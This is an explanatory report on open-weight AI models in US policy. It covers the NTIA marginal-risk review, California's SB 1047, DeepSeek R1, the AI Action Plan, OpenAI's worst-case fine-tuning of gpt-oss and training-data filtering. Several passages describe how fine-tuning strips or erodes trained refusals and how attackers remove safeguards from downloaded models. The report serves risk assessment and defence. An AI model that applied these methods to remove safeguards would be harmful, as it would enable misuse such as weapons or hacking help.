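# Open-weight AI models in US policy: safety, competition and the place of smaller developers in federal programmes

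## What open weights are and what the dispute is about

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. A large language model has billions of them. According to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, the file that holds them can be several hundred gigabytes. After training, the developer can keep the file on its own computers and sell access to the model, or publish it online. American officials, companies and researchers have been arguing since at least 2024 about how the government should treat developers who publish their weights.

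Nearly all of the dispute arises because publishing a model's weights gives control of the model to anyone who downloads them, and the developer cannot take that control back. A hospital can then run the model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone, but a criminal can also run it without being monitored.

### From closed to fully open

Users can reach a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only through its developer's service or an authorised host. They type into an app or have a program send requests through an API (an interface that lets one piece of software use another). The provider sends back the model's answer, and the weights stay on its servers.

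An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, whether or not it also publishes the training data and code. Meta, the owner of Facebook, released a current example, Muse Spark Open, on 15 October 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Anyone can download it from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, or from several cloud providers.

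A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and training code. Ai2, an American non-profit research institute, published five such models on 30 November 2026. *Introducing Olmicro* presents the models, which have between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, along with 1,707 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. The models are research tools, far too small to compete with Claude. Fully open models can be much larger. The largest in a September 2026 release by the research institute IFM has 375 billion parameters, according to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*.

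The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, sets out seven levels of access, some of which fall between open and closed. A company can let customers adapt a model through its API without releasing the weights, or it can publish the weights, data and code but restrict how people use them. The term "open source" properly implies published code and data and a licence with few conditions. Most downloadable models fall short of that, though companies and politicians often call any downloadable model open source. Meta's own licence for Muse Spark Open, for example, lets many developers use the model for free but sets some commercial terms.

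In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma break an AI system into eight components, including computing power, data, weights and labour, and argue that each can be more or less open. They object that policymakers reduce this to a yes-or-no question, usually about weights. The objection is fair when the aim is to check a model for bias or copyright problems, since weights alone do not reveal what went into them. The yes-or-no question about weights is easier to defend when the concern is misuse, because someone who has the weights has a working model and does not need the training data to do harm with it.

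### What a holder of the weights can do

The most immediate gain is privacy, because an organisation that runs a model inside its own network sends no data to an outside firm. However, it needs the hardware and people who know how to use it. Meta advertises that Muse Spark Open runs on two Apple desktop computers, but these are Mac Studios with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each, and CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* cautions that open-weight models can take a lot of computing power and expertise to run at scale. Meta also lists seven companies that will host the model for customers, but a business that uses one of them is again sending its data to an outside firm, although it can choose which one.

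Researchers who have the weights can also study a model's internal calculations, whereas customers of a closed service mostly see its outputs. These researchers can run tests that a company might not permit and compare results with others who have the identical model. Bengio and colleagues judge that having more investigators makes it more likely, but not certain, that someone will find a harmful flaw. Attackers can use the same access to look for weaknesses that similar closed models share.

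How much a researcher can inspect depends on what the developer has published besides the weights. With Olmicro's checkpoints, a researcher can search the training run for the point at which a given ability appears, or restart training from there with a different method. Ai2 reports that researchers had asked for open models they could study on modest hardware. Someone with only the finished weights cannot trace the training run, identify the sources of the training data or reproduce the model.

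Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a task or changes its behaviour. It is cheap. The lighter methods take a few hours on a single high-end chip, according to AI Central, whereas Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Their examples of fine-tuning include adapting a model to a minority language, legal drafting and medical note-taking. Some closed services also sell fine-tuning, but the provider decides what customers may do with it.

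Distillation, which comes up often in arguments about Chinese developers, means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It requires those outputs but not the stronger model's weights, so keeping a model closed does not prevent it.

A downloaded model also stays as it is. Providers of closed models retire old versions. AI Central reported that when Anthropic withdrew two Claude models from its API in mid-2026, every application built on them had to switch to another model or stop working. Anyone running an open-weight model on their own machines can keep using the same version. This is very useful to a scientist who wants to repeat last year's experiment, or to a manufacturer that has spent months testing one version, even when a better model exists.

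Finally, the holder can pass the model on, altered or not. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* reports that Hugging Face carries more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, the family published by the Chinese company Alibaba. A licence may set conditions on sharing, which matter to a company with lawyers and assets but have very little effect on an anonymous user.

### What the developer gives up

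Everyone who uses a closed model goes through its developer, which can keep records of requests, notice a customer who keeps asking about pathogens, and close the account. The developer can do none of this when someone runs a copy of the model on hardware the developer doesn't control. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues, names five properties that set downloadable models apart: broader access, greater customisability, the ability to run and adapt the model locally, the developer's inability to monitor use, and its inability to rescind access. The first three are the reasons people download models, and a developer probably could not offer them without accepting the last two.

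When a closed model has a flaw, the host fixes it once for everyone. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that the fix works only where the people building on the model choose to adopt it. A bank has good reason to adopt it, but a fraudster who benefits from the flaw has good reason to keep the old version.

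Withdrawing an open-weight model is harder still. Hugging Face and similar sites can take it down, which Bengio and colleagues think is a real barrier for many casual users. But people who have already saved copies still have them, and any of them can post the file again elsewhere. If a developer discovers a dangerous ability a month after release, it can do little more than warn people and ask the hosting sites for help.

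In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced models. Nobel and colleagues argue that open-weight frontier models could not have met its requirements on monitoring and post-release duties, because developers cannot patch copies they do not control or enforce safeguards on them. A law written with closed models in mind can therefore effectively ban open ones, even if it does not mention them.

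How much irreversibility matters depends on the model, and a 275-million-parameter research model doesn't need to be recalled. Bengio and colleagues accept that, for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits of publication may outweigh the added risk. Much of the dispute therefore concerns marginal risk and capability lag. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Capability lag is the time open-weight models take to match a closed model's abilities.

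### Why trained refusals survive publication poorly

Safeguards are measures against misuse. The developer of a closed service can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, monitor patterns across accounts and ban users. If one safeguard fails, another may catch the problem. Most of these safeguards run on the developer's own computers, so they do not cover copies that others run once the weights are published. Only the safeguards trained into the model reliably come with the weights.

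Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's trained refusals by accident. Refusal is a learned tendency stored in the same weights as the model's other abilities, and fine-tuning changes those weights. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a fine-tuning method that preserves refusals, reviews earlier studies in which benign fine-tuning weakened them. A firm that adapts a model to summarise its contracts may therefore end up with one that refuses less, without intending or noticing it.

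Some people deliberately remove safeguards from open-weight models. An interim update in Bengio's series, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), cites analyses that found numerous open-weight models fine-tuned to perform harmful tasks or to disable safeguards, and describes the technical protections for such models as immature. This is good evidence that safeguards are removed in practice, but much weaker evidence of harm, because the number of altered models does not show how many crimes were committed, and some of the people who alter models are researchers or hobbyists.

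Developers can still add safeguards before they publish a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) sorts safeguards by the stage of a model's life at which they apply, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. For an open-weight model, most of the protection has to come from the early stages. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data looks like the most promising option. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that this can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful knowledge from the model.

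Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because its weights are public, and reports strong safeguards in the risk categories it measured. Later fine-tuning can wear away this training like any other, so good results for the model as shipped would not show how altered copies behave.

### The agencies and the developers

Three federal bodies recur in the dispute. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, tests American and foreign models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and makes voluntary agreements with their developers. The Department of Energy, which oversees the national laboratories, carries out much of the Genesis Mission, a White House-led programme to speed up scientific research with AI. The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for a large share of academic research, and NSF's *Super Intelligence*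 calls the agency a major federal funder of work on AI.

The Trump administration now prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general. CAISI's official page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though its published model assessments still carry the old initials. CAISI's parent agency is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It joined the Genesis Mission in August 2026, and NIST says the programme aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

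A smaller developer is a company or non-profit that trains its own models with far less revenue and computing power than the largest laboratories. Ai2 and Arcee AI of San Francisco are two examples. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* describes Arcee as a company of about 30 people that trained its largest model, Trinity Large, in a 33-day run. *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that Arcee's whole 2025 line-up cost about $20 million, including salaries. It also reports that a funding round in September 2026 raised at least $150 million, by one source's account, and valued the company at more than $1 billion. Arcee is small by the standards of AI, though not by those of most industries. In the first quarter of 2026 AI start-ups raised $255.5 billion, and nearly two-thirds of it went to OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

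Many companies that publish weights, or plan to, are large or well funded. By August 2026, Reflection AI had raised more than $2 billion but had not yet released its first open model. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies depend on, builds an open model family called Nemotron. It has also invested heavily in Reflection and two other open-weight companies, and is buying Hugging Face. Meta is among the largest companies in the world. OpenAI and Google publish the weights of some models and sell access to others.

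These companies have their own reasons for publishing. Free models give people a reason to buy Nvidia's chips, whoever made the models, and Nobel and colleagues warn that technology giants can use openness to entrench their power. So a policy that rewards open release may benefit Nvidia and Meta most, and a programme for small firms may well fund some that keep their weights private. The merits of one policy are therefore not enough to justify the other.

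Few of the leading companies oppose open models outright. Mint reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI expressed broad support for them but stressed the trade-offs. Anthropic's Dario Amodei raised their possible misuse in cyber and biological attacks. The remaining dispute is over whether publishing weights adds danger beyond what people can already do without them, whether it helps competition and, if so, which competitors benefit, and whether the federal government's security and science programmes should work with developers who publish weights.

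## The Commerce Department's 2024 review and the test of marginal risk

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. It required the Secretary of Commerce to consult companies, academics and the public on what happens when developers publish the weights of powerful models, and to recommend a policy. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, carried out the review. NTIA asked for comments in February 2024, received 332, held two public events and reported in July.

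NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, but to watch for signs that it should. It based this advice on marginal risk. Most people in the dispute accept that idea but disagree about what to compare a new model with, and the choice can determine whether a release looks harmless or reckless.

### What NTIA weighed

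The executive order covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning models with at least tens of billions of parameters and abilities that could seriously threaten security or public health. NTIA counted a risk from such a model as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater when developers published the weights than when they kept them private. It had to be greater than the risk from smaller AI models or other technologies, such as search engines. And it had to come from future releases and add to the risk from models people could already download. NTIA included the last condition because restrictions work best on models that are still private.

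Few risks clearly met all three criteria. NTIA found that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did, and noted that an attacker would also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. The evidence on cyberattacks was unclear, though NTIA thought that help with phishing and similar deception might add the most risk in the near term. The strongest evidence of harm concerned sexual images of children, and of adults who had not consented, which people were already making with downloadable image models. But those models were too small to fall under the order's definition. Size was also a poor guide to the ability of text models. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests.

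NTIA expected open weights to help businesses that build products on models, since they could adapt one without paying to train it or depending on a supplier that might cut them off. It doubted that open weights would change competition much among developers of the most advanced models, who need enormous computing power. Meta expected to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, while leading universities had hundreds.

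NTIA also worried that rival countries could use American open models for military purposes and so get around American limits on chip exports. At the time, it wrote that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models developed abroad.

NTIA considered three policies. Restricting weights might keep dangerous abilities from some attackers, but it would hamper safety research, might drive investment abroad, and would achieve little if other countries kept publishing comparable models. Accepting or promoting openness would burden developers least, but would leave the government less able to anticipate dangers. The third policy, which NTIA chose, was continuous monitoring. It judged the evidence too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and thought a ban would cut off much of the evidence the government needed. In a fact sheet of 30 July, NTIA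 (2024) described its recommendations as support for making the key components of powerful models widely available, which is rather more favourable to openness than the report itself.

### How the monitoring would have worked

NTIA wanted the government to begin by collecting evidence, including by standardising audits of advanced models and requiring them where appropriate. Closed models were an important part of this because open models tend to match their abilities within months or years. NTIA also wanted criteria for deciding which models should be tested before their developers published the weights. Agencies would fund research and keep a list of specific risks, each with indicators to track, thresholds and possible responses.

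Officials would then compare the indicators with the thresholds. They would also measure the capability lag, which is the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. NTIA called this the "policymaking runway", treating it as time in which to make a decision. It admitted that the government could not yet monitor or respond to many of the risks, and called for more technical, legal and social-science staff.

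The government would act only when marginal risks substantially outweighed marginal benefits. It could then prohibit a release, limit public access to a hosted service, or restrict the weights to approved researchers. It could also leave the weights unrestricted and instead tighten controls on dangerous materials or improve phishing filters.

NTIA gave a sample grid for weapons, based on how much training a person needs to make one with a model's help and how hard the materials are to buy. Under the grid, if someone with a specialised master's degree could make the weapon using materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. If the law already regulated the materials heavily, the government could choose not to act. But if an average adult could make the weapon, the government should restrict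 models even where the materials were heavily regulated.

NTIA acknowledged that, under this plan, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after someone had released a dangerous model. The government would then have time to act only if that model was closed and open models had not yet caught up. Monitoring could therefore prevent harm only if closed models stayed ahead and some agency had the legal power to act in that time. NTIA did not examine the question of legal powers in detail.

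### The six steps, applied to phishing

For at least part of its analysis, NTIA took its definition of marginal risk from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). Its 25 authors were mostly academics, but some worked for Meta or Hugging Face, which have an interest in open models. The paper proposed six steps for assessing one kind of misuse at a time and tried them on seven earlier studies.

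One was a 2023 study by Hazell of spear-phishing, in which a criminal sends an email tailored to a particular victim. Hazell argued that language models could help criminals do this on a large scale. The six steps apply to it as follows:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Hazell did this clearly: people with little skill plan the scam and leave the writing to a model.
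2. Establish the existing risk without open models. Criminals sent such emails long before there were language models. Hazell gave examples of successful scams but did not estimate how much damage they do overall.
3. Establish the existing defences. Email services and operating systems filter out suspicious messages, whether a person or a model wrote them. Hazell said little about how well the filters work.
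4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, given those existing risks and defences. Hazell did not examine whether open models help scammers get past the filters.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the new risk. Hazell discussed using AI for defence, but not how robust current defences are or whether people need more.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. To conclude that cheaper emails will mean more victims, one has to assume that the filters will fail. Hazell did not analyse that assumption.

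Kapoor and colleagues said that gaps like these do not make a study wrong. Hazell's study could be right about what models can write and still leave open whether publishing weights makes phishing worse. Answering that question would require comparing how many victims scammers reach with no AI, with a closed model and with an open one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) partly addresses this with a method for estimating the risk from several kinds of attack, including phishing, first without AI and then with every attacker making full use of it. The difference between the two estimates is the contribution of AI as a whole. The share due to open weights may be much smaller, because a scammer can also get a polite, fluent email from a closed chatbot.

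Six of the seven studies were incomplete. The exception concerned AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Kapoor and colleagues also made two preliminary assessments themselves. They found a considerable marginal risk from non-consensual sexual images, because people can fine-tune an open model to depict a specific person and run it on a laptop. The marginal risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities was low, because attackers already had tools for that and the provider of a closed model cannot easily tell an attacker's request from a defender's. In one comparison, ChatGPT and Meta's open-weight Llama 2 both spotted the flaw in the same piece of code. This second assessment assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically favour attackers. Testers had reason to re-examine those assumptions in 2026.

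The framework is good at exposing a missing comparison but less helpful to an official who has to decide before anyone has made it. Kapoor and colleagues wanted policymakers to consider further intervention once research had shown a significant marginal risk, which puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. That is reasonable for phishing, where the harm from each release is limited and defenders can adapt, but harder to accept for a biological weapon, where proof might not come until an attack. Kapoor and colleagues also noted that their framework does not cover unforeseen dangers or weigh the risks of a release against its benefits.

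### Choosing what to compare with

In the 2026 safety report, Bengio and colleagues object that small increases in risk can add up. If each of ten releases raises the expected damage from some crime by 5% over the previous level, each looks tolerable by itself, but together they raise the damage by 63%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that if the baseline moves up with every release, total risk can climb without anyone noticing. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that the growth could be exponential, and rejects judging an open-weight release against the developer's previous one.

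Competition makes the problem worse. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that if a company may count its rivals' models as part of the baseline, each company can cite the others' releases to excuse its own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked down Google DeepMind because its safety policy allowed it to count competitors' models this way when deciding whether to deploy its own.

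A fixed baseline would prevent the creep. Evaluators could compare what a person can do using each new model with what they can do using a search engine, as many studies of weapons risk already do. But once anyone can download a capable open model, stopping a second model that is no better will prevent very little harm, and a fixed baseline would still count the whole danger against the second developer.

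The objection therefore rules out one way of using marginal risk but does not refute the idea itself. An official deciding whether blocking a particular release would reduce harm should compare it with the models already available, while one deciding whether open models as a group have become too dangerous should compare today's risk with the risk before they existed. Kapoor and colleagues allowed for several baselines, and NTIA cautioned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to publish another. But NTIA's third condition compared new releases only with existing ones, and a government that relied on it alone could approve each release in a series whose combined risk it would have rejected at the outset.

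Evaluators should report the increase in risk in absolute terms, whichever baseline they use. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives the example that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Phishing is common, so even a small percentage increase could mean many more victims.

### SB 1047 and other people's copies

While NTIA was finishing its report, California's legislators were debating a bill that would have put legal duties on developers. They passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) at the end of August. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It was meant to prevent "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage.

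The bill required a developer to write a safety plan before training a covered model. The plan had to explain how the developer would test whether copies and modified versions of the model could cause critical harm, and how the tests allowed for later changes, including the removal of safeguards. The developer had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor any copy or modified version posed an unreasonable risk, and could not release the model if such a risk remained. It also had to be able to shut down the model and every copy under its control.

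Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in *Fortune* in August 2024 that the bill would punish developers for what others did with their models. She feared that the shutdown rule would deter people from building on open models, and that the damage would fall mostly on universities and small companies. Kapoor and colleagues had already argued, without referring to this bill, that open developers would find it extremely hard to meet duties covering downstream use.

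The bill's defenders answered these points in *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*. The shutdown rule did not reach copies that other people had downloaded. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a model had no obligations as a developer. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. "Reasonable care" was already the standard in negligence law, so developers who failed to take it could face lawsuits with or without the bill.

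The text of the bill supports the first of these replies, and Li's fear of a shutdown looks misplaced. The second reply answers most of the concern about a direct burden on smaller developers. Arcee's entire 2025 line-up, for example, cost far less than the $100 million threshold for a single model. Smaller developers still faced an indirect burden, because many of them build on models that large companies publish. If Meta had decided that publishing its best model was too great a legal risk, these developers would have had to use a weaker one. The penalties were large enough to matter. *Guide to SB 1047*, by thezvi, puts the fine for a first violation that led to harm at 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, which would exceed $10 million for a covered model.

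The main difficulty was the duty of care over modified copies. The developer of an open model would have had to meet the standard before release, for changes that strangers would make later. If there was no reliable way to make safeguards permanent, the developer could have removed the dangerous ability before publishing or kept the weights private. Supporters could fairly reply that the rule was meant to have this effect, since a model that could help kill thousands of people once someone removed its refusals should not be available for download. The number of models the rule would have kept private depended on how courts read "unreasonable risk".

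The bill also addressed the baseline problem by excluding harm from publicly accessible information only if the information came from sources other than covered models and their copies. A developer therefore could not excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's equally large model gave the same answers. Yet according to the summary, judges would also be expected to ask whether the attacker could have done the harm anyway, and a rival's downloadable model might well have made that possible. The courts never had to resolve this, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

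### DeepSeek's R1 and the AI Action Plan

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model trained to reason through problems in steps. President Trump took office the same day and revoked the executive order that had commissioned NTIA's review. According to Bengio and colleagues, R1 performed comparably to OpenAI's closed model o1 on a number of benchmarks. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 only four months earlier. A week after R1 appeared, Nvidia lost close to $600 billion in market value in a day, and Trump called the model a wake-up call for American industry.

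R1 weakened the case for restricting American weights on national grounds. NTIA had warned that restrictions would achieve little if other countries published comparable models, and China now had one available for download. The fear shifted from China depending on American open models to the rest of the world depending on Chinese ones. R1 also raised the baseline for measuring marginal risk, so an American company could now publish a model of similar ability and plausibly argue that it added little to what anyone could already download.

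None of this made open models safer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* uses R1 to show why a comparison on the day of release is not enough. Better reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can still use prompts to get around the model's refusals. The framework therefore calls for new evaluations after release when defined triggers are met. R1 also suggested that the lead time NTIA's plan depended on could be very short. Four months is little time for an agency to detect a danger, agree on a response and put it into force. However, matching o1 on benchmarks does not prove that R1 equalled it in every dangerous skill.

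The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, about a year after NTIA's report. The plan left the decision to publish a model with its developer and said that the federal government should create a supportive environment for open models. It gave commercial reasons, such as freeing start-ups from dependence on a closed provider. It also made the strategic argument that America needed leading open models founded on American values, because open models could become global standards. This was close to the policy of promoting openness that NTIA had considered but not recommended. The plan also gave NTIA a new task of bringing companies and others together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

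The plan kept some of the monitoring by calling for CAISI to evaluate advanced models for national security risks and examine Chinese models for vulnerabilities and censorship. But it set no threshold at which the government would consider restricting weights. In 2026 the White House went further by excluding open models from its testing programme.

The plan's other measures for open models mostly concerned computing power. Start-ups and academics often cannot afford the long contracts that large cloud companies require, so the plan proposed that the government work with industry to develop a financial market for computing power, like the spot and forward markets where traders buy commodities for immediate or later delivery. For researchers, it proposed expanding the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot programme led by the NSF that gives them access to computers, models and data.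 Technology companies would contribute more of these resources, and the government would build a lean permanent organisation to run the programme.

NTIA had also favoured NAIRR as a promising way to subsidise open research, so the two administrations agreed on this point. The market for computing power was a newer idea, and likely to be more useful to a start-up that needs a thousand chips for a month than to one that cannot pay for them at all. The plan could not appropriate money, so how much either group gained would depend on what Congress and the agencies did next.

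## OpenAI's gpt-oss and what a developer can check before publishing weights

The AI Action Plan let developers decide whether to publish their models. Thirteen days later, on 5 August 2025, OpenAI published its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, whose licence lets people use and change them freely. The larger has 117 billion parameters and fits on a single high-end chip. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss several times for more safety testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's first new open-weight LLMs in six years are here*. It had also withheld the full version of GPT-2 over fears of misuse, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

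In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b for misuse in biology and hacking to estimate how dangerous anyone else could make it. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the model refused harmful requests as released, but the team argued that a determined attacker will change the model first.

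### Training a model to do its worst

OpenAI imagined an attacker who has technical skill, can collect specialist data and can spend $1 million or more on computing, but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attacker, OpenAI used the same training software as for its own reasoning models. It first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to almost zero while the model kept its general abilities, so its safety training offered no real protection against someone with these resources. OpenAI then trained one version further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles. It kept both versions private.

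OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes tests of whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to the level OpenAI calls "High" in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, High means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. OpenAI published the weights after answering no to both questions, though it had not committed to letting the answers automatically decide the release.

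The answers depended on the comparison models. Three of the four main ones were open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking), which served as a baseline because attackers could already download them. The fourth was OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. If the worst-case gpt-oss scored lower than o3, it was presumably below High as well.

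In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that laboratory workers rarely write down. It scored lower than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests and was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI also ran four sets of outside tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. On average the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on these, and 3 to 5 points better than R1 with a browser. It was generally the strongest of the open models. But when Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss as released, without a browser, on most tests some other open model already scored about as well.

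The hacking version solved slightly more professional-level puzzles than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model, including o3, scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. Most failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but much less so for someone trying to stay unnoticed inside a live system.

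OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field. In the model card, OpenAI said plainly that the release would not advance open models. Wallace and colleagues wrote more cautiously that it might add a small amount of new biological capability.

The evidence for low marginal risk is stronger than the evidence that gpt-oss was below High. OpenAI did not fine-tune the Chinese models, so its comparison probably exaggerated how far gpt-oss was ahead of them, which makes the finding of low marginal risk safer. The test against the High threshold may have underestimated gpt-oss, because Wallace and colleagues had fairly little training data and gave the model only simple tools. They acknowledged that a better effort might have brought out more capability. There was also little room for error in biology, since OpenAI had treated another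 of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in July.

They also warned that small open models might reach High if progress continued at the same pace. OpenAI's test was therefore a good argument for publishing this model in August 2025, but not for publishing a stronger one later.

### Different attackers, different answers

Few developers have reported anything similar. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reviews the documents for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, one per organisation. The documents for six mention choosing training data with safety in mind, but only those for gpt-oss report tests of what happens when someone tampers with the model. The other developers may have run such tests without publishing them.

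Meta assumed a much weaker attacker in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses a 32-billion-parameter coding model it released. It assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, so it did not test malicious fine-tuning, though it planned to include such tests in future. The report compares the model with three open ones, including gpt-oss-120b, and finds it no more dangerous. For example, Meta's model solved 10 of 40 hacking puzzles, while the others solved between 7 and 11.

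That assumption is hard to defend for a model anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that a skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered copy, which people with no special skill can then run. The attacker Meta considered would therefore not need to be an expert. The low scores still suggest that this particular model added little danger. But Meta noticed that models sometimes described in general terms how to solve a puzzle without attempting it, possibly because of their safety training. Fine-tuning would have shown whether they could do more.

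*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes that developers state which attackers they are worried about before they begin testing, much as medical researchers register a trial's plan in advance. The profile would cover the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Readers could then see that OpenAI and Meta had ruled out quite different things. The tests would still not be conclusive, because one failed attempt to make a model dangerous does not prove that others will fail.

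### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can also try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). The researchers came mainly from EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, and UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body.

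Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, could then pick out the harmless ones. During the main phase of training, the researchers removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total. In a shorter final phase, one version of the filter again removed every flagged document, about 9%, while another used the classifier and removed about 5%.

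The researchers tested the filtered models with questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. On the harder form of the test, in which a model cannot compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce their general knowledge. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing biology by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. The best existing safeguards that developers add after training withstood less than a tenth as much. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid one of those later safeguards.

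This is probably because training a finished model to suppress a subject tends to hide the knowledge without removing it, so a little more training can uncover it. If the model never had the knowledge, an attacker has to find material on the subject and teach it to the model from the beginning.

Filtering training data does not stop a model from using information supplied to it later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well, so a model with a search tool could look up much of what it had missed. The researchers reply that an attacker could then use the search tool without the model. That is fair when the answer is in one easily found document, but less so when the attacker must combine information from many. Adding another safeguard made the models worse at using supplied passages, but none of the combinations withstood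 an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

The models were also small, weaker than others of their size and not trained as chatbots, and the tests were multiple-choice. A model a hundred times larger might infer some of the missing facts from the rest of its training data, so it is not safe to assume that it would lack the filtered knowledge. Filtering also seems to work better on precise knowledge than on general tendencies. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models did not reliably resist producing it. Hacking knowledge may be harder to filter than biology, since defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge.

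OpenAI's experience was less encouraging. It filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved its use of text from several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not made the same reduction. This result is compatible with *Deep Ignorance*, because halving the biology text in the training data is very different from removing a subject altogether, and OpenAI published too little about its filter for anyone to tell how thorough it was.

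### Opening access in stages

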